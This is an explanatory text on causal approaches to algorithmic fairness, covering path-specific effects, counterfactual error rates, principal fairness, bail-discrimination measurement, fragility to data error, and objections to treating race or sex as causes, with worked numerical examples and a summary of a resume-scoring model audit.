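The indirect part of a gap can combine influences that a court would treat differently, such as certificates and postcodes. A path-specific effect isolates one of these influences. It measures how the decision would change if a change of group acted only along chosen paths, while everything on the other paths stayed as it would have been in the original group. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (2025) uses this method to study how racial differences in pulse-oximeter readings of blood oxygen affect treatment in intensive care.

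Business necessity can then be stated as a list of permitted paths. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a spectrum. At one end only the direct path is forbidden, which they identify with the ban on disparate treatment. At the other end every path is forbidden, which is disparate impact in its most extreme form. Business necessity determines where between the two a particular employer should be:

| Permitted paths | Points the employer must remove | Gap that may remain |
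| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23 | 0 |
| Those from home region | 20 | 3 |
| Those from home region and through certificates | 10 | 13 |

The middle row would be strange to apply. Home region affects hiring only through certificates, so the employer would have to give credit for certificates that people earned because they lived near the centre, but not for those earned because of their faith's schools. In law, an employer may demand a certificate that the job requires, whatever the reason some applicants lack it.

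A list of permitted paths also doesn't limit how heavily an employer may rely on them. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) points out that earlier path-based rules, including one by Nabi and Shpitser (2018), required the effect along every forbidden path to be zero but did not limit the effects along permitted paths. It proposes that the attribute should have the same effect on the prediction as on the true outcome along each permitted path.

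Suppose, as before, that 80% of certificate holders and 60% of other applicants would perform well. Then 73.6% of the advantaged group and 68.4% of the disadvantaged group would do so. Here are the parts of both gaps, with the signs changed where necessary so that each column adds up:

| Part | Gap in hiring | Gap in true performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 10 points | 0 |
| Indirect | 10 points | 4 points |
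| Spurious | 3 points | 1.2 points |
| Total | 23 points | 5.2 points |

Even if both kinds of path through certificates are permitted, the proposed rule allows a gap of only 5.2 points, not 13. The employer would have to reduce the weight it gives certificates until it matches how well they predict good work. This requirement brings the causal definition closer to the law, which requires evidence that a practice is job-related.

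However, the rule suits scores better than decisions. An employer that hired every certificate holder and no one else would choose the applicants most likely to perform well, but it would hire 68% of one group and 42% of the other. This 26-point gap is five times the gap in performance, because a cutoff exaggerates differences in risk or ability, as it does for COMPAS.

### Does this reconcile statistical parity with predictive parity?

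Statistical parity and full predictive parity cannot both hold when base rates differ, except in degenerate cases. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that the two are nevertheless complementary, because one corresponds to permitting no paths and the other to permitting all of them. If no path is permitted, the prediction must have no association with the attribute, which is statistical parity. If every path is permitted, the prediction must reflect all the differences between groups in the true outcome, which they say leads to predictive parity. Permitting only some paths gives a requirement between the two.

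They tested this on COMPAS data, comparing white defendants with all others. The table again adjusts the signs so that the parts add up:

| Part | Rearrest | Northpointe's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 0 points | 6 points |
| Indirect, through criminal record and charge | 5 points | 8 points |
| Spurious, through age and sex | 3 points | 4 points |

Plečko and Bareinboim imagined a court that permits only the influence of age and sex. The spurious part would pass, because the difference between 3 and 4 points could easily be due to chance. The other two parts should be zero but are not, so Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that the predictions violate anti-discrimination doctrine. Their conclusion depends on which influences the imagined court permits, a choice they describe as arbitrary. Many real courts would probably consider a defendant's record relevant to the risk of reoffending.

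Plečko and Bareinboim then trained a classifier for each of four lists. The classifier trained with no permitted paths had the smallest parity gap but was furthest from predictive parity. The one that permitted age, sex, criminal record and charge had the largest parity gap but was closest to predictive parity, and it was more accurate. The impossibility result therefore still holds, as they acknowledge when they describe their results as a trade-off. People who disagreed about which measure to use will now disagree about whether to permit the path through prior offences. This is still an improvement, because lawyers and criminologists have relevant expertise on prior offences and because there is now a rationale for compromising between the two measures.

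Predictive parity also matches the far end of the spectrum less closely than the argument implies. Their theorem about predictive parity covers only graphs with no common causes, although they say that the essence is the same when there are common causes. And a classifier can follow the rule for permitted paths without satisfying predictive parity. Suppose that group affects performance only directly, and that 50% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 would perform well. If an employer predicts success for a random 50% of group 1 and a random 30% of group 2, group has the same effect on the prediction as on the outcome. But among the people predicted to succeed, 50% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 would perform well, so predictive parity fails.

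### PopResume

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, used permitted paths to audit AI models that score job applications. Audits of such models have often taken a resume and changed the name on it. This can reveal a reaction to the name, but not an effect through qualifications, because both versions have the same ones. Yu and colleagues wanted resumes on which qualifications differ by sex and race as they do among American workers, so they built 60,884 of them:

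1. From a 2023 Census Bureau survey they drew the sex, race, age, state and education of employed people aged 18 to 44 in five occupations: nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers.
2. They used a long-running household survey to predict each person's years of experience.
3. They drew first names from Social Security records according to sex and age, and surnames from census figures according to race.
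4. Fixed rules turned each profile into a resume with fictional schools and employers. No resume stated the applicant's sex or race.

Four language models received the resumes as text: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Four models that can also process images (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite again) received pictures of the resumes, with and without a computer-generated photo of the applicant. Each model scored each applicant's suitability for the job from 0 to 100. The models date from 2023 to 2025, so the results may not describe current ones.

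Yu and colleagues divided the effect of sex or race on the score into three paths. They treated the path through education and experience as business necessity and the path through name and state as "redlining", meaning the use of proxies for a protected attribute. Whatever remained was the direct effect. Since qualifications and proxies might influence each other, they averaged the results of changing one first and then the other. Here are some of their estimates for sex, in score points. Positive numbers favour men:

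| Model and job | Total | Direct | Name and state | Qualifications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, software developers | −0.03 | −0.88 | −0.78 | 1.63 |
| Llama, teachers | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Gemini (text), accountants | 1.08 | 5.25 | −6.21 | 2.03 |
| InternVL2, construction labourers, no photo | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.07 | 0.01 |
| InternVL2, construction labourers, with photo | 7.16 | 7.36 | −0.39 | 0.19 |

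The first row is the clearest case of cancellation. GPT-4o-mini gave male and female software developers almost the same average score, but only because men gained 1.6 points through their education and experience and lost about as much through the other two paths. Yu and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects cancelled in 6 of their 120 combinations of job, attribute, model and format. In the second row, nearly all of the men's advantage came through qualifications, and neither of the other effects was statistically significant. An employer could defend that gap by showing that the qualifications were necessary for teaching. Qualifications were the only significant path in 6 combinations, name and state were the only significant path in another 6, and both qualifications and proxies mattered in 53.

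Yu and colleagues did not turn the scores into hiring decisions, so they had no selection-rate ratios to compare with these results. A total effect near zero is not equivalent to passing a test for disparate impact, although they treated it that way. Groups with the same average score can have different selection rates if one group's scores are more spread out. The total effect also adjusts for other characteristics, such as age, while a selection-rate ratio does not. An auditor who computed ratios for the software developers might therefore have found a disparity. Most of the effects are small, a point or two out of 100, and their importance would depend on how many applicants scored close to the cutoff.

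Yu and colleagues found a significant direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases without photos. They conclude that the models infer sex or race from the rest of the resume and then use it. But if a model infers sex from a first name, the effect passes through the name and belongs to the proxy path. The only other details on these resumes that could reveal an applicant's sex are state, education and experience, which also have their own paths, so the true direct effect should be zero.

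The most likely explanation is that Yu and colleagues simplified the data for their estimates. They replaced first names with categories such as "male-typical", grouped the states into four regions, and reduced seven levels of education to three. If differences within a category affect a model's output, that effect is counted as direct. This would explain results like the one for accountants, where two large effects in opposite directions nearly cancel. Adding the direct effect to the effect of name and state gives a more believable figure of about 1 point in favour of women. For software developers, the effects still nearly cancel after the same addition, with 1.66 points in favour of women and 1.63 in favour of men, unless some of the direct effect really belongs to education.

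Direct effects are easier to interpret when there is a photo, because a photo shows a person's apparent sex and race and is not part of either indirect path. Adding photos noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. For InternVL2 and construction labourers, the effect rose from 0.14 to 7.36 points in favour of men. Yu and colleagues caution that the photos may also have differed in other ways, such as hairstyle or glasses. They have not yet tested whether their method can recover a bias of known size deliberately built into a model.

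### What the method needs

Dividing a gap among its causes first requires a causal graph that the parties accept. Plečko and Bareinboim make this easier by sorting variables into four sets: the attribute, the decision, variables that the attribute may influence, and variables that it does not. An analyst does not need to know how the variables within a set affect each other, but must still decide whether a variable such as home region is a cause or an effect of religion.

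The analyst must also have measured the intermediate variables, because any influence that does not pass through a recorded variable counts as direct. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) attributes about 16 points of the 19-point income gap between men and women in the Adult data to the direct effect of sex. If women are more likely to have interrupted their careers to raise children, and the data do not record this, the 16 points include the effect of those interruptions along with any discrimination by employers. The direct part of the COMPAS gap may likewise include indirect effects if Northpointe uses facts about defendants that are missing from the public file.

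The third requirement is that no unrecorded factor influences both the intermediate variables and the decision. Suppose diligence helps people earn certificates and do well in interviews, and members of the disadvantaged faith need more of it to earn a certificate. Certificate holders of that faith will then be more diligent, on average, than those of the other faith. If the employer hires both groups of certificate holders at the same rate, it is holding the disadvantaged group to a higher standard, but the estimated direct part will be zero.

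Experiments help only partly. Matched applications that differ only in the stated religion can test for a direct effect. But *D*(1, *W*(0)) also depends on which certificates people would have earned in another faith, and no experiment can show both those and the ones they earned in their own. If an unrecorded factor is a serious possibility, an analyst can instead calculate the range of values consistent with the data, as *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) does, but the range may be too wide to settle a dispute.

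Defenders of causal methods can reply that every adjusted statistical measure relies on similar choices without stating them. Comparing men and women within departments at Berkeley treats the choice of department as an acceptable reason for a gap, and comparing pedestrians with the same estimated risk treats risk as another. Plečko and Bareinboim observe that people who discuss the Berkeley figures are usually arguing about mechanisms, if only implicitly. The reply is right about the choice of what to adjust for, which a graph makes easier to challenge. It is less convincing about the assumption that there are no unrecorded common causes. The admission figures are enough to show that Berkeley's departments admitted men and women at similar rates, but showing that sex had no direct effect on admission requires evidence about applicants' unrecorded qualifications, which the figures do not contain.

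## What if the decision itself changes the outcome?

A decision can change the outcome that an error rate depends on, or prevent anyone from observing it. A defendant in jail has little chance to reoffend, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

Suppose each of two groups has 100 people who would offend if released and 100 who would not. A risk tool flags 70 of the first kind and 30 of the second in both groups, so its true error rates are all 30%. An auditor tests the tool on old cases, in which judges had detained 60 of the would-be offenders in group 1 and 20 in group 2. The detainees did not offend, so the records count them as non-offenders. Suppose also that, among would-be offenders, the judges had detained the same share of flagged and unflagged people:

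| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded as not offending | 100 + 60 = 160 | 100 + 20 = 120 |
| Flagged, among those | 30 + 42 = 72 | 30 + 14 = 44 |
| Recorded false positive rate | 45% | 37% |
| Recorded false negative rate | 12 of 40, or 30% | 24 of 80, or 30% |
| Recorded positive predictive value | 28 of 100, or 28% | 56 of 100, or 56% |

The tool works equally well for both groups, but the auditor would find it harsher on group 1 because past judges detained more of the people in that group who would have offended if released. The positive predictive value is 70% in both groups but appears to be twice as high in group 2 as in group 1.

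The false negative rates are right only because the judges' choices were unrelated to the flags. In practice, judges and tools both rely on criminal records. If the tool had flagged every would-be offender the judges detained, the recorded false negative rates would be 75% and 38%. Leaving detainees out of the test would not help, since these rates already cover only people who offended after release.

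These records contain no mistakes, unlike biased arrest records, but they describe what happened under the old decisions. A judge needs to know what would happen if the defendant went free.

### Fixing the decision

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, proposed judging a tool against the outcome that would occur under one fixed decision, usually the decision not to intervene. Let *D* = 1 mean detention and *D* = 0 release. *Y*(0) is then 1 for people who would offend if released, and *Y*(1) is 1 for people who would offend even if detained. Counterfactual equalized odds requires

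P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y*(0) = *y*, *A* = 1) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y*(0) = *y*, *A* = 2), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1.

Counterfactual predictive parity requires

P(*Y*(0) = 1 | *Ŷ* = *ŷ*, *A* = 1) = P(*Y*(0) = 1 | *Ŷ* = *ŷ*, *A* = 2), for *ŷ* = 0 and *ŷ* = 1.

These are the ordinary criteria with *Y*(0) in place of *Y*. The tool in the example satisfies both. When the groups differ in how many people would offend if released, the two criteria conflict just as the ordinary ones do.

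The same definitions apply to decisions, with *D* in place of *Ŷ*. In Nilforoshan and colleagues' college admissions example, the fixed decision is admission, and they apply counterfactual predictive parity only to rejected applicants. Parity holds if the same share of each group's rejected applicants would have graduated if admitted.

In *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020) showed how a tool with equal recorded error rates can harm the group in greater need. In their hypothetical school district, 40% of students in group 1 and 20% in group 2 would fail without a tutor. Of the students who would fail without one, the district already gives tutors to 60% in group 1 and 40% in group 2. A new tool flags 80% of the students who failed and 10% of those who passed in both groups.

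Suppose tutoring always works. Then 60% of the group 1 students who needed a tutor passed, and the tool flags only 10% of students like them. Altogether it flags

- 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 10% = 38% of the students in group 1 who need a tutor, and
- 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10% = 52% of those in group 2.

If the district gave tutors to exactly the students the tool flagged, the share of needy students with a tutor would fall from 60% to 38% in group 1 and rise from 40% to 52% in group 2. Group 1's share would fall because the district had helped it more in the past. According to Mishler and colleagues, group 1 ends up worse off than before whenever tutoring prevents more than half of the failures that would occur without it.

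Adjusting a tool to equalize its recorded error rates can also create a disparity. Coston and colleagues simulated 100,000 people in two equally risky groups. Treatment cut everyone's risk by 90%, but 71% of one group received it and only 40% of the other. The original risk scores had equal error rates when measured against outcomes without treatment. (These rates were calculated by averaging scores instead of counting flags.) The recorded rates differed by at most 2 points, and a standard method adjusted the scores to make them match. Measured against outcomes without treatment, the false negative rate then rose from 50% in both groups to 58% in the group with more treatment and 64% in the group with less. The adjusted scores were therefore worse at identifying people who needed treatment, especially in the group that had received less of it.

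They also tested the idea on more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The intervention was an investigation, and the outcome was another referral within six months. They trained one model on all recorded outcomes, and another only on calls that the county had not investigated. The first model underestimated the risk in cases where an investigation had helped. If the county investigated half of all calls, the first model would have missed nearly half of the cases in which social workers later placed a child outside the home. The second would have caught 73%.

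The second model was poorly calibrated by race on the usual test because the county had investigated Black families more often, which reduced their recorded risk. The model was well calibrated for both races when compared with estimates of what would have happened without an investigation. Error rates in these data were already similar by race, so Coston and colleagues did not try to equalize them and demonstrated the harm of doing so only in a simulation.

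### Estimating the missing outcomes

The records show *Y*(0) only for people who were released. To estimate it for the others, Coston and colleagues make three assumptions:

1. The decision about one person does not affect another person's outcome.
2. No unrecorded factor influences both the decision and *Y*(0).
3. Everyone had some chance of release.

Released defendants can then stand in for detained defendants with the same record. The simplest method is to train a model on released people and use it to predict everyone's risk. Coston and colleagues add a correction based on the model's error for each released person, divided by that person's chance of release.

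Suppose four defendants have the same record, a predicted risk of 30% and a 25% chance of release. The judge releases one, who offends. The correction is (1 − 0.3)/0.25 = 2.8, and the average risk for the four becomes (4 × 0.3 + 2.8)/4 = 1. If the released defendant had not offended, the average would have been 0. In both cases the prediction cancels out, and the released defendant's outcome becomes the estimate for all four. If instead the chances of release are wrong but the risk predictions are right, the corrections average out to zero. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because only one of the two models has to be right.

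The second assumption fails if, for example, judges detain people for threatening behaviour in court that the records do not mention, and neither model can correct for this. Coston and colleagues think the assumption may be reasonable for hotline calls, because the call screeners relied mostly on information in the data.

### Principal fairness

Two people who would both offend if released may respond differently to detention. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argue that a fair decision maker should treat people alike if the decision would affect them in the same way, which depends on *Y*(0) and *Y*(1) together. Principal fairness requires

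P(*D* = 1 | *Y*(0), *Y*(1), *A* = 1) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y*(0), *Y*(1), *A* = 2)

for each of the four combinations of potential outcomes. They give each combination a name and invent figures for 500 people in each group:

| Kind of person | Offends if released? | Offends if detained? | Group 1 detained | Group 2 detained | Rate in both groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous | Yes | Yes | 120 of 150 | 80 of 100 | 80% |
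| Preventable | Yes | No | 70 of 140 | 80 of 160 | 50% |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| Safe | No | No | 30 of 150 | 40 of 200 | 20% |

The judge satisfies principal fairness exactly but fails the other criteria:

| Criterion | Rate compared | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical parity | Detained, among all | 50% | 44% |
| Counterfactual equalized odds | Detained, among those who would offend if released | 66% | 62% |
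| Counterfactual equalized odds | Detained, among those who would not | 29% | 25% |
| Counterfactual predictive parity | Would offend if released, among the detained | 76% | 73% |
| Counterfactual predictive parity | Would offend if released, among the released | 40% | 36% |

Counterfactual equalized odds fails because it combines dangerous and preventable people into one category of would-be offenders. Dangerous people make up a larger share of this category in group 1 than in group 2, and the judge detains them more often than preventable people. The judge could raise the detention rate for would-be offenders in group 2 from 62% to group 1's level by detaining ten more preventable people in group 2. But the judge would then detain 56% of preventable people in group 2 and 50% in group 1, which violates principal fairness.

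Equal rates can satisfy principal fairness even when they are not sensible. This judge detains 80% of the people whose crimes detention would not prevent, but only 50% of the people whose crimes it would prevent.

If nobody can offend while detained, the dangerous and backlash categories are empty and principal fairness is the same as counterfactual equalized odds. Imai and Jiang report that some defendants in their data did commit crimes in detention. The difference between the two criteria matters more in lending, because a loan can improve one household's finances and ruin another's.

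Like the other criteria based on the decision comparison, principal fairness does not test whether group membership affects the decision. Imai and Jiang describe a rule that detains people above a cutoff on a recorded characteristic unrelated to offending. The cutoff is higher for group 1, but group 1 also tends to have more of the characteristic. These differences cancel, so the rule detains 36% of every kind of person in both groups and satisfies principal fairness. Yet it would detain 20% of all people if everyone belonged to group 1 and 60% if everyone belonged to group 2.

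Principal fairness is also harder to estimate, because nobody can observe both potential outcomes for one person, which is why Mishler and colleagues use only one. Imai and Jiang assume that no unrecorded factor influences both the decision and either potential outcome. They also assume monotonicity, which here means that detention never causes anyone to offend, so there are no backlash people. Anyone who offends in detention must then be dangerous, and anyone who does not offend after release must be safe. The share of dangerous people is the average risk under detention, and the share of safe people is one minus the average risk after release.

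The monotonicity assumption can create a false disparity. In the table above, which includes 100 backlash people, formulas that rely on the assumption would imply that the judge detained 29% of safe people in group 1 and 25% in group 2. The true rate is 20% in both. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) applies principal fairness to an experiment that varies whether judges receive a risk assessment. For each kind of person, it compares the largest gap between groups when judges see the assessment to the largest gap when they do not.

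### Bail decisions in New York City

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, measure disparate impact without assuming that the records contain everything the judges saw. They define it as a difference in release rates between white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential, which is *Y*(0) in the notation above. A defendant has misconduct potential if, once released, they would miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ended.

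For each judge, let Δ₀ be the white release rate minus the Black release rate among defendants without misconduct potential, and Δ₁ the same difference among defendants with it. If *μ* is the share of all defendants with misconduct potential, the judge's disparate impact is

Δ = (1 − *μ*)Δ₀ + *μ*Δ₁.

A judge who satisfies counterfactual equalized odds has a disparate impact of zero. (So does a judge for whom Δ₀ and Δ₁ have opposite signs and cancel.)

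Arnold and colleagues began with 1.46 million arraignments between November 2008 and November 2013. After removing cases such as those that ended at arraignment, they had 595,186 cases before 268 judges. The judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants, either without conditions or on bail that the defendant paid. After adjusting for court and shift, the researchers found a gap of 6.8 percentage points.

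Defendants usually appear soon after arrest before whichever judge is on duty, so judges in the same court and shift see similar defendants. This allows three steps:

1. For each judge and race, count the defendants who were released and then committed misconduct, and those who were released and did not.
2. Estimate the average risk for each race, meaning the share of all its defendants who have misconduct potential.
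3. Divide the first count by the number of defendants with misconduct potential, and the second by the number without it. The results are the judge's release rates for the two kinds of defendant.

Applying the third step to the raw figures for the whole city gives:

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released, no misconduct | 56.3% | 46.4% | |
| Released, misconduct | 20.4% | 23.1% | |
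| Estimated average risk | 34.6% | 43.6% | |
| Release rate without misconduct potential | 56.3/65.4, or 86% | 46.4/56.4, or 82% | 3.8 points |
| Release rate with misconduct potential | 20.4/34.6, or 59% | 23.1/43.6, or 53% | 6.0 points |

About 39% of all defendants have misconduct potential, so the disparate impact is 0.61 × 3.8 + 0.39 × 6.0 = 4.7 points of the raw gap of 7.2 points.

The second step is the difficult one. A judge who released everybody would reveal the average risk directly, but no judge does. Arnold and colleagues therefore plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, and extended the pattern to a release rate of 100%. They tried three kinds of curve:

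| Curve | Average risk, white | Average risk, Black | Disparate impact | Share of the 6.8-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points | 79% |
| Quadratic | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 points | 79% |
| Local linear (follows nearby judges more closely) | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points | 62% |

They prefer the last estimate, which gives the smallest disparate impact, and summarize it as about two-thirds of the gap. The rest reflects the difference in average risk. By the same estimate, 87% of judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The disparity was smaller among newly appointed judges, lenient judges and judges who saw a higher share of Black defendants.

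The result does not depend heavily on the curve. If the white average risk is 34.6%, the Black average risk would have to be 51.6% for the disparate impact to disappear, a gap nearly twice as large as the one they estimated. They also used the outcomes of lenient judges to calculate limits without a curve. At a release rate of 90%, the disparate impact must be between 4 and 7 points. The finding also held when misconduct meant only missing a court date, the only risk New York told its judges to consider. This version is less vulnerable to biased policing. If the police are quicker to rearrest Black defendants, the main estimate of those defendants' risk is too high and the estimate of disparate impact is too low.

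One check was less conclusive. When Arnold and colleagues allowed judges' behaviour to change more flexibly over time, the estimates stayed similar but became too imprecise to rule out zero.

### Does the measure detect bias?

This measure has the same infra-marginality problem as ordinary error rates. The judge in the earlier example detained everyone with a 60% chance of reoffending. If the groups are of equal size, the formula gives a disparate impact of 43 points out of a 50-point gap in release rates, even though the judge applied the same cutoff to everyone and the risk estimates were accurate.

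Arnold and colleagues intend their measure to include such cases, which economists call statistical discrimination. To separate statistical discrimination from racial bias, they built a model in which each judge sees an imperfect signal of a defendant's misconduct potential and releases defendants below some level of risk. They found evidence of bias, since judges appeared to tolerate more risk from white defendants. Among defendants whom a judge only just released, the misconduct rate was 65% for white and 58% for Black defendants. The difference is about twice its standard error, so it is borderline significant. The judges' signals were also less accurate for Black defendants, which made judges rely more on the group's average risk. Because that average was low enough for release, the poorer signals increased Black release rates.

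The model's estimate of disparate impact was 4.7 points. When Arnold and colleagues removed both the bias and the difference in signals, the estimate was 3.9 points if they adjusted the decisions about Black defendants and 6.2 if they adjusted those about white defendants. Even unbiased judges with equally good information would therefore have had a substantial disparate impact, because average risk differed by race. The study doesn't show that judges' prejudice caused two-thirds of the gap.

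The finding still matters for disparate-impact law, which does not require bias. Arnold and colleagues think a plaintiff would probably need evidence like theirs but might need more, such as a better way of deciding whom to release. Their measure does not identify a better way, because it compares defendants under the judges' existing practices.

### Auditing an algorithm

An algorithm is harder to audit in this way than a judge. The records show what happened to the people a judge released, but some of the people whom an algorithm would release were detained. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, take up this problem for bail. They call a person's suitability for release "qualification", and show that an auditor needs four unknown quantities:

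- the average qualification of white people and of Black people, and
- for each race, the covariance between qualification and the algorithm's recommendation, which measures how far they go together.

To see why these are enough, let *Q* = 1 for people who would not commit misconduct if released, and *R* = 1 for people whose release the algorithm recommends. Within each race,

P(*R* = 1 | *Q* = 1) = P(*R* = 1) + Cov(*R*, *Q*) / P(*Q* = 1).

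Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 70% of a group, 60% of the group are qualified, and the covariance is 0.06. The algorithm then recommends release for 0.70 + 0.06/0.60 = 80% of the qualified people and 55% of the unqualified people, by a similar calculation. Repeating this for the second group gives the gaps that the bail study measures. The auditor already knows the overall recommendation rate, since the algorithm makes a recommendation for everyone.

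### How much could flawed data change the result?

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, calculated how far a measure could be from the truth for a given amount of error in the data. They considered three kinds of error:

- The recorded outcome differs from the one that matters, as when an employer uses performance reviews to represent the quality of work.
- Part of the population is missing from the data.
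- Another policy of the same organisation affects the outcome. A bank that charges one group higher interest, for example, makes its members more likely to default.

They looked for these problems in standard fairness research data sets that concern a real decision. Every data set had at least one of the problems, and about 60% had all three.

Their method starts from a causal graph and a limit on the amount of error, such as 5% of outcomes being wrong. A program then searches for the largest disparity consistent with the graph, the limit and the data. The hiring table from the beginning, where the employer had equal error rates, shows how this works. Suppose that up to 5 of the 100 recorded outcomes in each group are wrong, in whatever way makes the gap largest:

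| Measure | Recorded gap | Largest possible gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rate | 12 points | 12 points |
| False positive rate | 0 | 14 points |
| False negative rate | 0 | 23 points |
| Positive predictive value | 17 points | 40 points |

Selection rates do not use the outcomes, but a few errors can change the other measures a lot when the denominator is small. Group 2 has only 30 good workers, so moving 5 of them changes the false negative rate considerably.

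Fawkes and colleagues ran their analysis on 14 data sets. For each, they trained 18 classifiers, using three types of model and six fairness criteria. On average, statistical parity was the least sensitive to error and predictive parity the most. Equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates fell in between, and equalized odds was more sensitive than either because its score is the larger of the gaps in those two rates.

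The order varied by dataset. Equal positive predictive values were the most fragile criterion on the Adult and COMPAS data. On the German credit, law school and *Ricci* data, equal false negative rates and equal negative predictive values (which concern the people predicted not to have the outcome) tended to be more fragile. The most extreme result came from a classifier trained on the Adult data to satisfy equalized odds. With up to 5% of outcomes wrong and 5% of the population missing, its true gap in error rates could reach the maximum possible.

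These are worst cases, and an auditor who knows how the errors arose can often narrow the range. For COMPAS, suppose that everyone the police rearrested had reoffended, and that whether the police caught a reoffender did not depend on the tool's prediction. Fawkes and colleagues proved that under these assumptions the recorded false negative rate is correct, however many offences the police missed. The same reasoning explains why the false negative rates in the first table of this section were right while the false positive rates were wrong. Fawkes and colleagues warn that an unrealistic assumption can make the range misleadingly narrow, and advise starting with as few assumptions as possible to see which ones most affect the result.

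## Can race or sex be treated as a cause?

Counterfactual equalized odds depends on what would have happened if a judge had made a different decision, which any judge could have done. Counterfactual fairness, the total effect of an attribute, and the division of a gap into direct and indirect parts depend instead on what would have happened if a person had belonged to another group. Some statisticians and philosophers doubt that "if this person had belonged to another group" has a definite meaning when the attribute is race or sex. If they are right, it is unclear what the resulting numbers measure.

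### No causation without manipulation

The older objection comes from the statistician Paul Holland, who held that something can be a cause only if an experimenter could, at least in principle, impose it on a person or withhold it. An employer can drop a diploma requirement at randomly chosen branches, but nobody can assign applicants to races. *Causes* quotes him as writing that causes are "experiences that units undergo and not attributes that they possess".

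Holland (2003), in *Causation and Race*, still gave race an important role in causal studies, because the effect of a real cause can differ by race. For example, under the first of the two possibilities considered at the start, the diploma requirement lowered hiring by 5 percentage points in group 1 and by 15 in group 2. The requirement is the cause, and group membership only determines whose results the analyst averages together.

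Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, and others reply that something can be a cause even if no experimenter can change it, as the Moon causes tides. This is a good answer to the objection that race is hard to change, but it leaves unclear whether the analyst is imagining that a person gave a different answer on a form or lived a different life from birth.

### Is the category separate from its effects?

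Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, raise the more fundamental objection that sex and race consist partly of the social facts that causal graphs show as their effects. They dispute modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a graph stands for a separate mechanism, which an analyst can alter while leaving the others unchanged. Dividing a gap relies on this assumption when it combines interviewers' treatment of one faith with the other faith's certificates.

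Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion to illustrate the problem. Suppose a graph has arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing that the Pope is infallible. If the arrows are modular, every Catholic could start attending Saturday services at a synagogue without changing what "Catholic" means or any of its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that such practices and beliefs are part of what Catholicism is. They compare this to a water molecule. If a chemist removes one hydrogen atom, what remains is a different substance, not water with one of its effects blocked.

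They say the same of sex at Berkeley. More men than women applied to study mathematics, and people associated mathematics with men. They think these facts are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in that society. They therefore doubt that admission rates in an imaginary world where both sexes applied to mathematics equally often would show whether Berkeley discriminated in the real one.

In another of their examples, an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but earlobes have no wider social meaning. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them as a type, rejecting them would become the kind of discrimination that worries us in the case of sex. So the facts that a graph records as indirect effects help explain why the direct effect is wrong. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann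 conclude that the traditional grounds for separating direct from indirect effects, and intentional discrimination from disparate impact, do not work. They propose diagrams of what makes up a category, alongside a moral argument about which ways of acting on it are wrong.

Their objection is more convincing when the imagined change covers a whole society than when it covers one application. They accept that a researcher could tell an employer that a particular Catholic never attends Mass and observe the decision, without changing what Catholicism means. A researcher could test the direct part of the gap at the invented employer, 10 of the 23 points, this way, one applicant at a time. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would deny that the result isolates religion from its practices, since an employer who dislikes a lapsed Catholic is still reacting to what Catholicism means. But the 10 points would still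 describe how the employer behaves. The indirect part is more vulnerable to the objection, because it depends on which certificates people would have earned if they had grown up in another faith.

### Changing what the decision maker perceives

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, avoid changing anyone's race by studying the decision maker's perception of it. An employer can read the same application under a name that suggests one race or another. Writing *D*(*r*, *x*) for the decision about an applicant with features *x* whom the employer perceives as belonging to race *r*, the effect is the average of

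*D*(white, *x*) − *D*(Black, *x*).

Treating perception as the cause also settles which variables count as consequences. If race acts from birth, almost everything on an application might be a consequence of it, and adjusting for any of those variables might remove part of the effect. Perception, however, begins at a particular moment. Suppose an interviewer learns an applicant's faith when they meet. Whether the applicant has a certificate was settled before the meeting, so an analyst can safely compare applicants with the same certificate status. But the interviewer's score for "manner" comes later and may reflect prejudice, so the analyst should not adjust for it. Greiner (2006) noted in *Causation and Manipulation, V* that entire lawsuits sometimes depend on this distinction.

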